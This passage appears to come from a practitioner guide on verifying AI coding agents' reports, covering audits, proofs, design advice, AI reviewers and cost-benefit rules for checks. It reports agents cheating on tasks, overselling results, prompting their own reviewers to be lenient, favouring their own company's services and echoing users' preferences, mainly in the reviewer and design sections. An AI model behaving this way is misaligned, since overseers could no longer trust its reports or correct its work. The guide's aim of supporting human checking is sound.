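The lead wrote "at least" because the calculation assumes that the second audit is as likely to find a defect the first one missed as a defect the first one found. Two runs of the same model will probably violate this assumption. They have the same training, so they tend to look in similar places for familiar kinds of mistake and miss the same unfamiliar ones. Their lists then overlap more than two independent lists would, which lowers the estimate.

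Suppose the shop really has 30 defects, and ten of them involve a combination of modules that neither agent thinks to examine. If the audits produce the same results as before, the lead will still calculate a total of 20 and expect four more, when 14 remain. If two runs produce identical lists of 12 defects, the formula gives a total of 12 with none left, but the second run may have repeated the first one's mistakes.

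Using a different company's model helps, but it doesn't make the audits independent. Peng and colleagues tested five models on the 22 recent attacks. If the models' misses were unrelated, their best scores imply that all five would miss about 3% of the flaws, or less than one of the 22. But every agent missed the same four flaws, and all or nearly all of them found another six. Flaws that are hard for one model are evidently hard for others. On the benchmark itself, no agent in any of the 26 combinations found either of the two vulnerabilities in one project.

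Curl's experience also suggests that AI-assisted searches overlap, since Stenberg notes that the project now often receives very detailed duplicate reports. But the searches don't overlap completely. A month after the Mythos report, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the same code, presumably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced 22 more issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

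The reviewer can make the second audit more independent by changing the method as well as the model. An experienced engineer could do it, or the reviewer could run a fuzzer, a program that sends many random or damaged inputs to the code and watches for crashes. The two audits should still cover the same code. If one agent examines the first six modules and another the last six, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high.

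### What proof can add

Tests and audits can find defects, but they can't show that none remain. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. It can establish that a program is free of a class of bugs (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025, *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*). For example, a test might show that an online shop rejects an order for minus three shirts, while a proof could cover every possible quantity.

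Someone writes the property in a precise logical language, and a person or an AI model then writes the proof. A small program called a proof checker examines each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this method suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Readers of a checked proof can rely on the checker instead of judging for themselves whether the agent's reasoning is sound, as they must with an ordinary audit.

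The main obstacle to formal verification has been the amount of work it takes. Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring it into the mainstream, because teams could verify much more software if verification took far less work.

A proof establishes only the property it states. Suppose an agent proves that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error if they run one operation at a time and their input stays below a fixed size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several operations at once, or functions that the test programs never call.

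Memory errors are also only one kind of security flaw. The curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and Stenberg counts 14 that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. A proof that curl had no memory errors would presumably have ruled out mostly the same ones, leaving about 67.

The reviewer's main job is therefore to read the statement of the property. An agent can prove something weaker than the reviewer wanted, perhaps by assuming that the input is already valid. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns that people new to Lean, a language for writing proofs, may trust an AI-written proof too readily once it passes the checker. In their own projects, the blogger keeps the statements in a separate folder and uses extra tools to confirm that each finished proof matches its statement.

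At the shop, an agent might prove that no order containing a quantity below one can reach the pricing module. The lead would need to check that "order" covers orders created in the admin panel as well as those from the storefront. If it does, the proof would rule out the defect that let someone order minus three shirts, for that version of the code, and nobody would have to search for other ways to trigger it. The proof would not show that the returns module accepts a refund larger than the original payment, because nobody had written a rule about refunds.

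## Checking a design recommendation

A reviewer can't tell whether a design recommendation is right on the day an agent makes it, but can check the facts it is based on. Experiments have found that models tend to favour their own company's services and to give more arguments for the option the user already prefers. To allow for these biases, a reviewer can ask the agent to argue against making any change, ask again while stating the opposite preference, and run a small trial that could show the advice to be wrong.

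### The best design depends on later changes

Suppose a developer is writing a program that searches Python files. The simplest design puts the rules for reading Python directly into the search code. If the program later has to search JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java too, the developer will have to rewrite much of it, and putting each language's rules in a separate part would have been better. That extra structure is wasted effort if nobody needs another language.

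The example comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. The agent sees only the current stage's requirements and the code it has already written. The requirements describe what the program must do, so the agent has to choose its internal structure.

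None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because each stage repeats all earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. When only the new tests at each stage were counted, the best score was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity collected in a few functions. They gave each function a weight:

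Weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

They then calculated the share of the total weight in functions that are hard to change safely because they have more than ten paths. The share averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough because one stage of a benchmark may require much more change than one commit to a mature project.

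Agents told to write a plan first produced code with less concentrated complexity, but the code still tended to deteriorate from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer stages with a plan (8.2%) than without one. A written plan is therefore weak evidence that the design will hold up.

The benchmark tests designs that agents build, which may differ from those they would recommend. Orlanski and colleagues did not restart the later stages from a good human design, so poor early choices, harder requirements and careless later edits may all have contributed to the decline. The results are still a reason for reviewers to ask how a proposed design would handle the next few changes the team expects.

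### Constraints the agent had to guess

An agent can satisfy every stated requirement and still break a constraint that nobody mentioned. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) ran 93 trials in which models built a small task-management system. In 90 trials, six models received the same intended architecture in one of five formats, such as prose, diagrams or code. In the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the functional requirements.

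Those three programs worked and included every required function. The intended design also required modules to exchange messages through a shared channel, but none of the programs had one. An AI marker gave them an average of 5.08 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for the programs Sonnet wrote when it had a prose description of the architecture.

The marker judged these programs against an architecture that Sonnet had never seen, and a simpler structure may suit such a small system. An automatic check of the architecture also gave the programs 96.8%. The low marks are weak evidence that Sonnet designs badly, but they show that it could not guess the design Canedo intended. The format of the description hardly affected Sonnet's scores, which ranged from 8.33 to 8.50, though it mattered more for weaker models. A team using a strong model can probably write its constraints in ordinary prose.

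Developers often seem to work out design questions through conversation. Wang and colleagues examined 376 software design tasks in 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Architecture tasks took a median of 11 exchanges, and none ended after the first. Questions about standard design patterns took a median of two.

These chats were with older models, and a long conversation could be a sign of poor answers. But an agent may have made the recommendation in its finished report without any such discussion. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners, eight of whom complained that models depend heavily on context. All eight had more than five years' experience, perhaps because experienced developers know more of the constraints that a model can miss.

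A wrong guess can lead an agent to recommend structure that the system doesn't need. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes extending a program that worked with GitHub to support GitLab, another site that hosts code. GitHub's users and organisations overlap in a way that GitLab's do not. The agent still proposed complicated logic to handle the overlap, and pointing it to the right documentation was not enough to correct this. It also proposed caching results but couldn't explain why. This is one developer's anecdote, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

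### Alternatives that are missing

*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a company where an agent drafts architecture documents from a template. For every decision, the document must name at least one alternative and explain why it was rejected. The agent's documents scored 89% on average for qualities such as completeness and consistency, compared with 58% for older documents written by people. But the scoring did not cover whether the design was sound.

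An agent that is required to name an alternative can name one that nobody would choose. The reviewer should look for two serious options that are easy to omit: leaving the system as it is, and making a smaller change that meets the same need.

Models may also overlook alternatives because they have fixed preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that LLMs strongly prefer Python and well-known libraries. These can be sensible defaults, since they help many teams work quickly and connect their software to other systems. But if an agent would recommend Python for almost any project, its recommendation is little evidence that Python suits the project under review.

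*The Invisible Hand* (2025) found a similar concentration in seven models' choices of cloud services, which run software or store data on another company's computers. The median Gini index was 0.80, where 0 means a model chose every provider equally often and values near 1 mean it nearly always chose the same one. The models mostly favoured Amazon, followed by Google.

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour the companies behind them. They wrote 20 sets of programming tasks for which several companies offered comparable services. They measured how often a model chose services from its own company or a close partner, then subtracted how often three unconnected models chose the same services, to account for a service's general popularity.

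Six of the ten connected models showed a statistically significant preference for their own side's services, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects as agents, the largest difference was 39.2 points. In the strongest case, a model that chose its own side's service in the first file used that provider again in 90.3% of later, unrelated choices. It might have made some of those choices anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many of them the first decision caused. The experiment did not include Anthropic's models.

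### Advice that follows the user's preference

A developer who asks "Should we split this into services, as I've been thinking?" has told the agent which answer they prefer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how such hints affect a chatbot's responses about general decisions. The chatbot's first response was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise points in favour of an option if the user leaned towards it. With standard opening messages, the chatbot gave more arguments for the user's side in 24 of 30 decisions and more against it in two.

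None of this evidence is about software architecture, but the same tendency would be hard to notice in a design report. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of excessive agreement, in which the model leaves out concerns or alternatives that would be uncomfortable to raise. Every sentence of such a recommendation could still be true. Another form is giving up a sound position because the user objects, even without a new argument. So if an agent drops its advice as soon as the reviewer questions it, that is poor evidence that the advice was wrong.

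A request for improvements also implies that something needs improving. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor each of 60 Java programs over ten rounds, without saying what to change. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, but across five models, the agents changed the code in about 85% of all rounds.

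Agents sometimes kept editing after saying that the code was good enough. On ten student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the rounds in which it appeared to say this. Jiang and colleagues found the statements by searching for typical phrases, so they may have misread some. Few real developers would make the same vague request ten times, but many ask an agent once what they should redesign. The experiment suggests that agents tend not to answer "nothing".

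### Liking a plan and understanding it

Felder and colleagues also traced the plans from their experiment through to the finished code. Each of the 16 developers had planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on, one in an ordinary planning mode and the other with WAYPOINT, the tool that lists assumptions and decisions separately. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help.

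| | Ordinary planning mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' requests followed in the finished code | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The developers felt more in control with WAYPOINT and better able to judge the plan's assumptions, and they were more ready to proceed. But they did no better on a quiz about the project and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

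The last row of the table covers requests in the accepted plan that the researchers could check afterwards. In the ordinary mode, most of the broken requests concerned tests or other verification that never took place. The separate list of assumptions may not explain the difference in results, because the two sets of requests differed and WAYPOINT also changed how the agent carried out the plan.

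All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required features, including one whose agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. A team that accepts a recommendation therefore has to compare the result with the plan as well as run the tests. Even if the result matches the plan, the plan could still have been a mistake.

### How to test the advice

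Models did little better than guessing when they chose between research proposals in *TASTE*, so an agent's preference for a design deserves little weight by itself. The agent's reasons are more useful because the reviewer can check them.

The reviewer asks the agent for every fact the recommendation depends on, with the evidence for each. WAYPOINT's labels are a good example to follow because they separate what the agent saw in the code, what it took from a named outside source, what it plans to test and what it has assumed. The agent should also list anything it could not inspect, such as another team's documents. The reviewer starts with the premises that would reverse the recommendation if they were false. Many are quick to check against an extracted list of dependencies or the project's history.

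The reviewer also lists the agent's predictions about how much work the design would take. A phrase like "a small migration" is too vague to check, so the reviewer asks which files, data and procedures would change, and what ongoing work the change would add. The reviewer can then roughly compare the prediction with a similar past change in the project.

**A reviewer can ask the agent for the strongest case for leaving the design as it is.** This makes it acceptable for the agent to recommend no change. About a third of the practitioners Wang and colleagues surveyed said models helped them find design flaws early, so the agent may well raise something useful. But the agent is arguing one side because it was asked to, so even a persuasive case doesn't justify abandoning the change until the reviewer has checked the facts in it.

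To check whether a recommendation depends on the team's stated preference, the reviewer asks the same question in two new sessions, changing only the sentence that says which option the team prefers. The reviewer should repeat each version a few times, because agents' answers vary even when the prompt is the same. If the advice changes with the stated preference, the reviewer should ignore the verdicts and combine the reasons, since each version will probably contain arguments that the other left out.

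Advice that stays the same may still reflect a fixed preference. An agent that favours its own company's database could recommend it whatever the user says. To check for such a preference, the reviewer can ask a model from an unrelated company, or name the alternatives and ask for a comparison against the team's requirements.

**A reviewer can test the advice with the smallest trial that could show it to be wrong.** The reviewer picks an important premise or predicted drawback and writes down in advance which result would count against the recommendation. One option is to make the next expected change twice, once in a copy of the current design and once in a rough version of the new one. Agents make such trials fairly cheap. In the WAYPOINT experiment, implementing each plan took agents an average of 15 to 22 minutes and cost about $3 to $4. A trial can reveal a drawback that the recommendation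 left out, though not how a design will work out over five years.

### Checking sentence E

The fifth sentence of the invented report is "Payments should become a separate service." The agent gives three reasons: payments has its own data, it changes more often than any other module, and the team could release payment changes without releasing the rest of the shop.

The head of the shop's team first checks how the code changes data. The payments module has 11 operations that write to the database, and nine of them change payments and orders in the same transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. When a customer pays, for example, the module records the payment and marks the order as paid in one transaction, so a crash can't leave the shop with only one of the changes.

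A separate service with its own database would lose this protection. It could keep the protection by writing directly to the shop's order records, but it would then still depend on the shop, because any change to how the shop stores orders could break the service.

The lead checks the other two reasons in the project's history.

| What the recommendation assumes | What the lead finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
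| Payments has its own data | 9 of 11 operations share a transaction with orders | False |
| Payments changes more often than any other module | 40 commits in the past year, the most of any module | True |
| The team could release payment changes separately | 29 of those 40 commits also changed orders | Mostly false |

The lead then asks for the strongest case for leaving payments where it is. The agent points out the shared transactions. It also suggests keeping payments in the main program but putting all the code that deals with the payment company behind a single interface, an option missing from its report. The agent did not know that the shop is about to change payment companies, which makes this option especially attractive.

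The lead's original request mentioned that the team was "thinking about services". To check whether this remark influenced the recommendation, the lead runs the request in six new sessions, changing only the remark. All three agents told that the team favours a split recommend one, as does one of the three told that the team would rather avoid one. Six sessions are too few to measure the effect, but the lead stops treating the recommendation as an independent opinion.

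One of the sessions produces a new argument that a separate service would keep card numbers away from the rest of the shop. The lead checks and finds that the shop never receives card numbers, because customers enter them on the payment company's page.

Finally, the lead has an agent build a rough payments service in a copy of the shop. The service can only take payments. If the split is as simple as the report implies, the payment and order records should still match after an interruption. The lead cuts the connection just after the service records a payment. The test customer has paid, but the order is still marked as unpaid.

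The trial doesn't rule out a separate service, since the team could write code to find and repair such mismatches. But the team would have to write and maintain that code for nine operations, and the agent did not mention this work in its report.

The lead replaces sentence E with "Keep payments in the main program for now, because 9 of its 11 operations share a transaction with orders. Put the payment company's code behind one interface before we change companies." Given the same facts, a team with different priorities could still separate payments from the main program, for instance if it was about to hand payments to another group of developers. The lead adds a note to reconsider if that happens.

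## Using a second AI model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer is a second model, or a second run of the same model, that judges an agent's work. It helps most when it has something the first agent lacked, such as a checklist or results from running the system. The best review agents catch about seven in ten known bugs in changes to open-source projects, and newer models reject correct code much less often than an early study suggested. But models make many of the same mistakes, and a reviewer that relies on the first agent's account may repeat it. These limits already matter, since 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey have agents review their own code.

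### How many bugs review agents catch

The 71.9% detection rate mentioned earlier comes from CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,800 code changes, with 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large company repositories. Each change had introduced a bug that developers later confirmed, either while reviewing the change or after merging it. The agent gets the change and the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug. Three models then compare the agent's comments with the known bug and decide by majority vote whether the agent found it.

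Anthropic's Opus 5 did best on the open-source changes. Its first five comments covered 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its overall rate was higher than the 47.7% that Opus 4.6 scored about five months earlier. These figures measure only recall. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark checks only for the known bug, so the other comments could identify real problems or be false alarms. The curl maintainers' verdicts on 45 reports are better evidence of precision.

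Agents missed more bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and when the changed lines alone did not reveal the bug. They also missed more when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the company repositories, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with nearly half in the open-source projects. High-level assessments nearly always depend on code in many places, so they probably resemble the harder cases.

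Six leading models almost always opened the faulty file (95.6% of runs) and usually commented on it (80.2%), but they identified the bug in only 56.2% of runs.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found much weaker judgement. They asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, to accept or reject finished changes to real projects, without telling them who had written the changes. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Many of the incorrect changes had probably passed the tests of the agent that wrote them, which would make their faults unusually hard to see.

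A reliable outside check was more useful, even when it gave no details. Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through sequences of 20 requests, each building on the last. Agents completed 51% of the sequences without feedback. They completed 59% when they received a message after each request that failed hidden tests and had one attempt to fix it. A reviewer that is right 53% of the time could not replace those tests, because it would also flag a lot of correct work.

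### How often they reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs with written requirements and asked whether each program met its requirement. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Asking for more usually made the models stricter. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 87.9% when it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix.

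These numbers need correcting. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found faults in the original data. The benchmark's released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. The benchmark's 533 pairs of programs also covered only 91 tasks, so one wrongly labelled program could count about six times.

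| Models and marking | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original marking | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original marking | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same marking, so the newer models probably account for most of the difference between them. Much of the later improvement comes from correcting the labels, because many programs labeled correct were wrong and the models had been right to reject them. The last row may overstate the models' performance somewhat, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The last two rows also include Java programs.

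Asking for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections in every row, but by much less than the original figures suggest. When the newer models rightly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests.

Even a low rate of false rejection can produce many false alarms if most of the work is correct. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty. At the rates in the last row, a model asked to explain and fix would reject nearly all 10 faulty programs and about five of the 90 correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be false. If only one program in 100 were faulty, about six of its seven rejections would be false.

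A reviewer can test many of these objections by running the proposed fix. Jin and Chen run the original program and the fix on the same inputs, and dismiss the objection if both programs behave identically or only the fix fails. In the replication, this method overturned 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, but also 11 correct rejections. Where the two programs give different results, a person can check that specific case against the requirement. Such fixes should be tested before anyone applies them, because after Farrag removed programs that later proved defective, 28.9% of the proposed fixes to correct code failed the tests or did not run.

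A second model that disputes a claim in a report should name the input, file or dependency that refutes the claim, because its objection may not come with a fix that can be run. In Jin and Chen's study, 48% of the explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of faulty logic, often without a testable example.

### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

As with repeated audits, a second review adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both models come from the same family.

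Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one collection of questions, they did so in about 60% of such cases, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Chance would produce agreement a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so two of the best reviewers may share more errors than two weaker ones. A reviewer can be wrong in many more ways than a model answering a multiple-choice question, so the 60% figure does not directly apply to reviews.

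Song tested how many errors reviewers find, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude had apparently written. Two fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such session and one review by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the writer's own model. Song also doesn't have the raw output of the same-model reviews, so the comparison is harder to verify.

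Which model writes and which reviews can matter a great deal if the reviewer is allowed to edit the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested every pairing of two agents, with one writing a program and one reviewing and changing it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
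| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude wrote better code on these tasks, so its drafts had fewer failures for a reviewer to fix and more working programs to break. Claude's review clearly helped Codex, but Codex got most of that benefit from reviewing its own work.

CRBugBench also gives little support for mixing models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol combine three independent reviews into one. When the same model wrote all three, the combined review pointed to 68.0% of the bugs that humans had caught before the code was merged, compared with 66.8% when three different models wrote them.

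On this evidence, the reviewer's strength matters at least as much as which company made it. It is sensible to use another company's model if it is about as strong as the first, and to have it report problems without changing anything. Agreement between models is limited evidence that no flaws remain, because the models can all miss the same flaw, as they did in the audits of attacked contracts.

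### What to show the reviewer

Ryan Greenblatt makes four observations about AI reviewers in his post for Redwood Research. Like his observations about overselling, they come from one expert user, who supports them with examples rather than counts.

- An agent that starts its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a less serious or critical review.
- An agent's write-up can persuade a reviewer that the work succeeded when it did not, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
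- Reviewers' ratings can be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat and exaggerate achieve less but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and describes the kind to look for.

Cheating here means getting a good result by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In one case, several agents had separately tried to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to compare and merge their methods. One method was blatant cheating. The merging agent did not flag this, and he wasted time having it refine the combined version. When he asked the agent about cheating, it identified the problem at once.

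He still finds separate reviewers useful. On fairly straightforward work, they give a reasonable picture if he asks for a critical review and tells them not to trust existing descriptions.

Yang and colleagues saw reviewers accept a false description too. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the code did not do what its comment and the change's description said it should, but every model they examined accepted the code.

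There is a case for withholding the first agent's report from the reviewer, but a reviewer cannot check claims it has not seen. One solution is to first give the reviewer the original request and access to the system, collect its findings, then show it the report and ask it to list every disagreement. The person in charge should write these instructions, since an agent may ask its own reviewer for too lenient a check.

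*The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that a reviewer that isn't told what the code is for can only check the code against itself. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request slightly improved the scores of the two weaker outside models and made almost no difference to the strongest, but Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Suppose the invented shop's team lead had shown a second model the agent's report and asked whether sentence B was right. The model could have opened the cited file, found the check for an earlier confirmation and agreed that duplicates could not occur. If the lead had instead asked it to find any way a customer could get two confirmations, the model would have had more reason to consider what happens when the connection fails.

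### Reading or running the system

Review agents rarely run code. On CRBugBench, 75% of their steps involved reading or searching files and 8% involved running code. Reading code uses fewer resources than running it, doesn't require a working copy of the system, and is enough to find many faults.

A reviewer can find bugs by running the software that they would miss by only reading the code. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. The code could extract the video's identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages Opus 5 tested. The other models missed some of the bugs that Opus 5 found this way.

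The reviewer's choice of tests also matters. Farrag showed models the results of running the examples printed in each requirement. This initially appeared to reduce false rejections by 1.5 percentage points, but the reduction was no longer distinguishable from zero after the labels were corrected. A faulty program can pass the obvious examples, as the shop's system did when the lead placed an ordinary order.

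### An open question or a checklist

An open-ended request can reveal problems nobody expected. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for a more comprehensive list, its detection rate rose by about five percentage points at similar cost. The same request barely helped Opus 5, which already reported more.

A checklist is better for problems that the reviewer would otherwise overlook or judge inconsistently. FaithDetector's list of likely errors and RepoProbe's weighted points, described earlier, are examples. But someone has to write the checklist, and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do it.

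In one method, an agent explores the project and writes about ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted by importance. It does this before anyone makes the requested change, so the patch cannot influence them. A second model then marks the patch against the criteria without running it. Writing a set of criteria typically cost $0.25, and marking a patch cost about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues applied this method to 7,291 patches for the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Given one patch that passed a task's tests and one that failed, the score ranked the passing patch higher about 83% of the time, on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They also set out which of their claims the results support:

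| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Marking a patch again with the same rubric gives a similar score | Supported |
| For a given task, patches that pass the tests tend to score higher | Supported |
| Ranking agents by the scores of their failed patches matches ranking them by tasks solved | Supported |
| The result does not depend on models remembering the published solutions | Partly supported |
| The criteria are fair and complete, and the verdicts are right | Partly supported, by individual cases |
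| The score measures how much of the requirement a patch meets | Not established |
| The results hold for other languages, benchmarks and models | Not established |
| The patch builds and runs | Not assessed |

Individual cases show why some claims remain open. One patch scored 0.943 out of 1 even though a badly formed line stopped the program from loading. In another task, four patches made the same effective change to one setting and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Scores also varied much more when the agent wrote a new rubric than when the second model repeated the marking.

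A human reviewer could use an agent's draft rubric for a high-level assessment, but should read it first and add anything else the team knows is important. The results for patches do not show how well this would work, because an architecture assessment has no test results to compare with the scores. It also makes sense to ask the second model the open question before showing it the checklist, so that the list does not limit its search.

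### Doing without human readers

Some practitioners have stopped reading code. In the process Bronsdon (2026) describes in *My Robot Army*, an agent makes a change and runs automatic checks, and then models from other families review the change. A lead model verifies their findings and repeats the checks on the exact final version. Bronsdon questions the lead model about exceptions and makes the decisions that need human judgement. He argues that people who read the code slow their agents down, but makes an exception for critical systems.

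In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) gives one reviewing model only the change, another the whole project and a third only the specification. He writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. He argues that no amount of human review ever guaranteed bug-free software, that much human review concerned style, and that extra passes by a model are now very cheap. Agents can also repair many of the bugs that get through.

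*The End of Code Review* (2026) makes a similar case in academic form and responds to several objections. One is that an unsure model may silently approve a change, whereas an unsure human reviewer will usually say so. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training them to abstain when unsure. Agreement would be a strong safeguard if the agents' errors were unrelated, but the measurements of shared errors suggest that they are often related.

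Martin concedes that it isn't safe to stop reading code and says he accepts the risk in exchange for speed. He also regrets that developers lose a way to learn the codebase and keep up with colleagues' work. That loss could make later assessments harder to check. Neither he nor Bronsdon reports how many errors reach users. Bronsdon's newsletter is sponsored by a company that sells a product for AI agents.

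CRBugBench suggests that human reviewers still catch bugs that an AI reviewer misses. Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, and adding the original human reviewers' findings raised the total to 82.1%. The humans were better at noticing problems that would make code hard to maintain, while the agents were better at finding severe bugs. The researchers drew about half of the bugs from human review comments, so the size of the human contribution depends on that selection. Yang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic review is reasonable only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

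The case for not reading code is also weaker for high-level assessments. Martin can try out a program to see whether it does what he asked, but trying out the shop would not have revealed that the admin panel bypasses the business rules layer, or that payments and orders share transactions. A person can check those claims without reading every line, by extracting the dependencies or interrupting a payment in a test copy, but still has to know which result would disprove each claim, and examine the evidence rather than rely on the second model's approval.

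## Deciding how much to check and in what order

A check is worth doing when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. For an agent's report, this usually means checking a few consequential claims thoroughly and leaving many minor ones unchecked. Checking a random sample of the minor claims gives a rough idea of how reliable they are, but a small sample is weak evidence. Sampling also can't reveal what the agent left out of the report. Teams can make checking easier by requiring evidence for each claim. In a small experiment, this produced better-documented reports with modest extra effort, but the work was not correct more often.

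### When a check pays

The decision depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the claim is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one.
- **L** is the loss from acting on the wrong claim.
- **c** is the cost of checking.

Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the reviewer pays c and still suffers from the errors the check misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. The check therefore pays when:

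p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent says that the team can undo a change to its database, and the team would lose 40 hours if the agent is wrong. The reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is wrong, and a two-hour rehearsal would reveal the problem nine times out of ten. The rehearsal is well worth doing because it saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 40 = 10.8 hours on average, far more than the two hours it takes.

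Another of the agent's claims is that it renamed 14 variables. There is a 5% chance that the number is wrong, and an error would waste an hour. Counting the variables would certainly reveal an error, so it would save 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 hours, or three minutes, on average. Since counting takes 15 minutes, this claim isn't worth checking.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule for agents that pass work to each other. They tested it almost entirely on simulated data, so their results show what follows from the assumptions rather than how well the rule works in real teams. In their model, the choice between a quick check and a thorough one depends on how much more effort the thorough check takes and how many more errors it catches. If reading the database change took half an hour and revealed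 the problem half the time, it would save six hours on average. The rehearsal takes an hour and a half longer than the reading but saves 4.8 hours more, so it is still the better choice.

The rule assumes that finding the error avoids the whole loss, that the check raises no false alarms, and that the result can affect what the team does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies when an agent should verify stored information, proves that a check is worthless if no possible result would change the decision. If the invented shop's team has already decided to keep payments in the main program, it gains nothing by checking whether a separate service would be easy to build.

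### Where the numbers come from

The best source for p is a team's own record of which claims turned out to be wrong. Published results can be a starting point. In their study of work reports, Yang and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of the claims they could settle were unfaithful. About 9% of OSS Scanner's reports to curl did not describe a real problem. For a claim that an audit found everything, p should be much higher, because the best agents in early 2026 found only about half of the known vulnerabilities in one benchmark.

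All of these figures come from particular projects and models, and even a team's own record can go out of date. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and engineering practice, Jarmak (2026) warns that a track record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and that reliability has to be reassessed when any of them changes.

The reviewer often doesn't need a precise estimate of p. The check is worth doing whenever p is greater than c / (d × L). For the database rehearsal, this threshold is 2 / (0.9 × 40), or about 6%, so a reviewer who is unsure whether p is 10% or 50% should do the rehearsal either way.

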